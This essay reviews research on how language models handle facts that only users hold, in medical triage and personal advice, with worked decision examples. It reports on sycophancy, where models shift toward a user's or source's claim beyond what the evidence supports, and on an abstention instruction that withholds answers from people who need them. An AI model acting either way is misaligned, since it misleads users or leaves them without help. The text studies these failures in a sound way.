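*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports an Oxford-led randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache at the cinema. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

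The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly, and searched the conversations for any mention of a relevant condition.

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 95% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 69% |
| Participant's final answer | under 35% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they were right about what to do. About 43% of all answers on this question were right, compared with 56% for the models alone.

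Of the 95 points, about 26 were lost before the model mentioned the condition and at least 34 afterwards. Part of the early loss came from users leaving out information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the information the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked.

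The later loss occurred when participants had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were right. Participants did little better than chance, since 39% of the conditions they listed were right. An assistant that asked perfect questions would still have to make its conclusion clear to the user.

The models were inconsistent too. Two people described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

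These models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the percentages are probably out of date. The participants also had every fact in writing, whereas a real patient has to notice her own symptoms. That could make the early loss larger, though she may describe an illness better when she is living through it.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to the real participants' scores. This is a reason to be careful with any benchmark in which software plays the user.

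### Do newer models ask?

MediQ, an early benchmark from 2024, gives a model limited information about a patient and lets it ask for more before it answers an exam question. One weakness, as *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) shows, is that a model can get a respectable score without asking for anything. Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, got 58–69% of the exam questions right when it had only the limited information and couldn't ask for more, compared with 86–91% when it had all the facts.

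*KlinikeBench* (2026) scores the model's questions separately. Each of its 333 clinical tasks lists things the model must ask. A strict pass requires asking all of them, along with the right diagnosis and a complete set of clinical actions.

| Model | Must-ask questions | Clinical actions | Diagnosis | Strict pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.4% | 49.8% | 90.7% | 28.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.9% | 44.1% | 90.7% | 29.4% |
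| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 39.3% | 87.4% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.1% | 12.6% | 74.2% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.6% | 6.6% | 51.4% | 0.6% |

The newest models are much better at diagnosis than GPT-4.1, but they are no better at asking the essential questions. Claude Opus 5.5 is slightly worse at asking them than its predecessor. A model can miss an essential question and still get the diagnosis right, because the other facts often point to the same diagnosis. When they don't, the missed question could matter a great deal.

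Models also request less information as a conversation goes on. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) counted how much information 32 models requested over three rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 made 12.0 requests in the first round and 3.0 in the last, and Mistral 3.1 Medium went from 2.6 to 1.1. Requests declined for all 32 models. Some decline is sensible, since there is less left to find out in later rounds, and a model that makes twelve requests at once may simply be requesting everything.

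Outside medicine, models seem less inclined to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on 100 office tasks each, with incomplete instructions and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, when they might already have built on a wrong guess. These are not the newest models, and models needn't ask in every task, because some missing details don't affect the result.

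*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. If the main problem is that models don't ask about ambiguity they notice, training should help, provided developers can find examples where asking was the right thing to do.

Hospital records don't mark cases where the user holds the missing facts, so *When and What to Ask* (2026) creates such cases. It takes a question with a known answer and removes details that the answer depends on, such as a dosage range, or makes them vaguer. It then lists what is missing and uses the list to grade the questions a model asks. The list can also guide reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good replies. The method can only remove facts that somebody wrote down, so it teaches a model to look for the kinds of facts that usually appear in writing.

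### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking when

(expected loss with the best advice now) − (expected loss with the best advice after the answer) > cost of asking.

The cost includes the user's time, any delay, and the chance that she gives up.

Suppose 1,000 parents send the same message: "My child has a fever and a rash. Do we need to go to hospital?" Twenty of the children have a dangerous infection. Keeping one of those twenty at home counts as a loss of 100 points, and a needless trip to hospital counts as a loss of 3. (All these numbers are invented and aren't medical advice.) Going to hospital is worthwhile when the risk is above 3/103, or about 2.9%. The risk is 2%, so if the assistant has to answer at once, its best answer is to tell everyone to stay at home, with an average loss of 2.00 points.

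The assistant could instead ask whether the rash fades when the parent presses a clear glass against it. Suppose the rash does not fade in 15 of the 20 dangerous cases and in 49 of the 980 others. Among the 64 children whose rash doesn't fade, the risk is 23%, so they should make the trip. Among the other 936, it is about 0.5%. The total loss is now 647 points, or 0.65 per child, from 49 needless trips and 5 missed infections. The question saves 1.35 points per child on average, so the assistant should ask it unless the burden of asking is greater than that.

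Now suppose the assistant asks how high the fever is. If 10 of the 400 children with a high fever have the infection, and 10 of the 600 with a milder fever, the answer changes the estimated risk to 2.5% or 1.7%. Both are below 2.9%, so the advice is the same either way, and asking this question alone doesn't help the decision. The answer is still informative, so uncertainty alone is an incomplete guide to what to ask. *CLAIM* (2026) uses measured uncertainty to guide a model's clarifying questions, which should help a model notice that something is missing, but whether to ask about it depends on whether the answer could change the advice.

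The value of a question also depends on the person who has to answer it.

| What happens | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Everyone goes to hospital | 2.94 |
| Everyone stays at home | 2.00 |
| The assistant asks, and a fifth of parents misjudge the rash | 1.38 |
| The assistant asks, and a fifth never reply and stay at home | 0.92 |
| The assistant asks, and everyone answers correctly | 0.65 |

In this example, misjudging the rash does more harm than silence, mostly because it sends so many healthy children to hospital. "Is the rash non-blanching?" is therefore a bad question, even though it is about the right fact. The assistant should explain how to check whether the rash blanches.

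### Giving the condition instead

The assistant could also say: "Press a clear glass against the rash. If it doesn't fade, go to hospital now. If it does, stay at home, but check again in an hour." A parent who follows this makes the same decision as one who answers the question, even if she never writes back. The advice also covers later changes, since a rash that fades at ten o'clock may not fade at midnight. And she doesn't have to reveal anything, which may matter more if the missing fact is about drug use or a violent partner.

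Conditional advice works best when one or two facts decide the matter and the user can check them herself. Five yes-or-no facts can produce 32 combinations, too many for a user to read through. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study had trouble choosing between even two or three suggested medical conditions. A question is better when the answer determines what to ask next, or when the user is likely to misjudge a fact and the assistant could help by asking exactly what she sees. If the decision is urgent, the assistant can give the conditional advice first and then ask.

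Abstaining is usually a worse choice than either. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, with and without an instruction to abstain unless they were highly confident. The instruction included the sentence "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." That may be a reasonable rule for an exam where a doctor can step in. A parent who gets no answer still has to decide whether to go to hospital, without knowing about the glass.

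### What she saw and what she concluded

A user who says "the rash does not fade under pressure" is reporting an observation that the assistant cannot make, and the assistant should normally raise its estimate of the risk from 2% to 23%.

When the user says "I'm sure it's nothing," the assistant should give that conclusion weight only to the extent that it rests on facts she hasn't stated. If she has described the fever and the rash, and is sure it's nothing because most rashes are harmless, the assistant has already taken all of that into account. Lowering its estimate of the risk again would be correlation neglect, the same double counting that misled the radiologists.

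But she may know something else. At a risk of 23%, the odds of infection are 15 to 49, and they would have to fall about tenfold before staying at home became the better choice. So her confidence should change the advice only if it rests on something at least ten times as common in harmless cases as in dangerous ones. "He has had this same rash for two years, and a dermatologist told us what it is" could well be enough, but "He seems cheerful" probably isn't. The assistant can ask what makes her so sure, then weigh the observations she reports instead of her conclusion.

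Some conclusions are harder to separate into observation and judgement. "He isn't himself" is partly each, and a parent may be right that something has changed without being able to say what. The assistant can ask how the child differs from usual, and it can give more weight to a vague worry than to vague reassurance, because ignoring a correct worry does much more harm here than acting on a mistaken one.

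### Updating and sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what a user seems to believe or want instead of using sound judgement. When the user has real evidence, sycophancy is hard to measure because a good assistant should change its answer too.

*BASIL* (2025) separates sycophancy from justified updating by comparing models with Bayesian updating, the standard rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Across its three tasks involving uncertainty, models shifted towards the user's view by more than the evidence could explain. Sycophancy usually increased the error in models that already overreacted to new information. A model that underreacts may get closer to the right answer by leaning towards the user, but only if she is right.

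*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports that models defer to other sources as well as to users. The researchers took exam questions that four models had answered correctly and added a statement supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models often switched to that answer, whoever the statement was attributed to. They switched more readily for an expert or a reference work than for the user, and the higher the source's stated accuracy, the more often they followed it. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's.

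The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference, which is hard to explain if the models were trying to please anyone. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models treat a user's assertion as evidence and give it too much weight.

Reducing sycophancy can also make a model less responsive to good evidence. In a test where half the suggestions were right and half were wrong, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it barely distinguished between an unsupported opinion and a credible source. Some of its resistance may be justified, since a model that is already accurate on a subject needs stronger evidence to change its answer. But that can't explain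 why prompts that warned against deferring to the user also made the same models less likely to follow the credible source. The two effects were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models). In open models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also weakened their response to reliable corrections.

These were exam questions, so the user had no facts that the model lacked. A model may reasonably doubt a user who disagrees with it about chemistry, but it has no independent evidence of whether a user's rash fades. A prompt that makes it more sceptical of users in general could make it discount what only the user can see. Shapira and colleagues didn't test reports of that kind, and it would be worth doing.

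The trade-off may be avoidable. *BASIL* tested two kinds of fine-tuning that reward a model for updating by the right amount, rather than for resisting the user, and both sycophancy and the distance from Bayesian updating fell significantly. A separate adjustment to the models' probabilities after training also reduced that distance. Rewarding the right amount of updating makes more sense than penalising agreement, because agreement is correct whenever the user's evidence is good.

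### One side of the story

A user can report only true facts and still mislead an assistant by leaving others out. Suppose someone describes three times a colleague undermined her, and asks whether to complain to their manager. Perhaps 90% of people with a hostile colleague could give an account like this, but so could 60% of people in an ordinary misunderstanding. The account then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, even a completely true account raises the chance that the colleague is hostile from 50% to just 60%.

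The assistant can't hear from the colleague, but it can ask the user what the colleague would say happened, or whether he treats other people the same way. It can also look for advice that is good under both explanations, such as talking to him before complaining.

Models do badly when the user holds the missing facts. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. On both topics, the assistant usually has little information beyond what the user tells it.

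An assistant's agreement can also strengthen a user's belief without adding evidence. Suppose she starts out 60% sure that her colleague is hostile, tells the assistant why, and it agrees. If she treats the reply as a second opinion with a likelihood ratio of 2, she becomes 75% sure, although the assistant had only her own facts to work with. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) prove more generally that even a perfectly Bayesian person who receives evidence selected to fit her current hypothesis grows steadily more confident in it and gets no closer to the truth. They also found that ordinary language models held back discovery and inflated confidence about as much as models instructed to be sycophantic. An assistant can limit this effect by saying that its view rests entirely on her account.

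An assistant can't check some claims. If a user writes "my doctor said I can take these two drugs together", she is reporting the conclusion of someone who may know much more than the assistant, including her kidney function and her other medicines. But the doctor may not have known about the second drug, or the user may have misremembered the advice. Asking "Did the doctor know you were taking both?" would resolve much of this uncertainty. If a mistake would be dangerous, the assistant should also suggest that she confirm the advice with a pharmacist, which takes only a phone call.

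Current models may be too easily persuaded when a user cites an authoritative source. When Shapira and colleagues had a lookup tool return a wrong answer, models often adopted it. Most models adopted it nearly as often when the user merely said that the tool had returned it. An assistant should consider how often people would make such a claim if it were false, and what happens if it is.

### What the developers say they want

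*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the character and behaviour it wants from its models, lists both harmful values and limited knowledge of the context among the main reasons an AI model might be unsafe or not very beneficial. A well-meaning assistant can therefore do harm just by treating a partial account as complete.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about their limits. A larger revision on 29 October added a section on context. Under this section, as Cornelißen (2026) describes it in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a model should keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action could have serious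 consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask, rather than decide without telling the user. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user before paying a supplier whose bank details have changed.

OpenAI's revised Model Spec also addresses sycophancy. Users can ask for a particular point of view, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a model shouldn't assume they want one based on its guess about what they would like to hear. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the spec.

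The bank details are an easy case because asking takes little time and a wrong payment is expensive. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples are also easy because several reasons all support the same answer, so they don't show a model what to do when the choice is difficult. The parent with the feverish child is a harder case because the risk is only 2%, she may misread the rash, and she might put down her phone before the assistant has finished asking.
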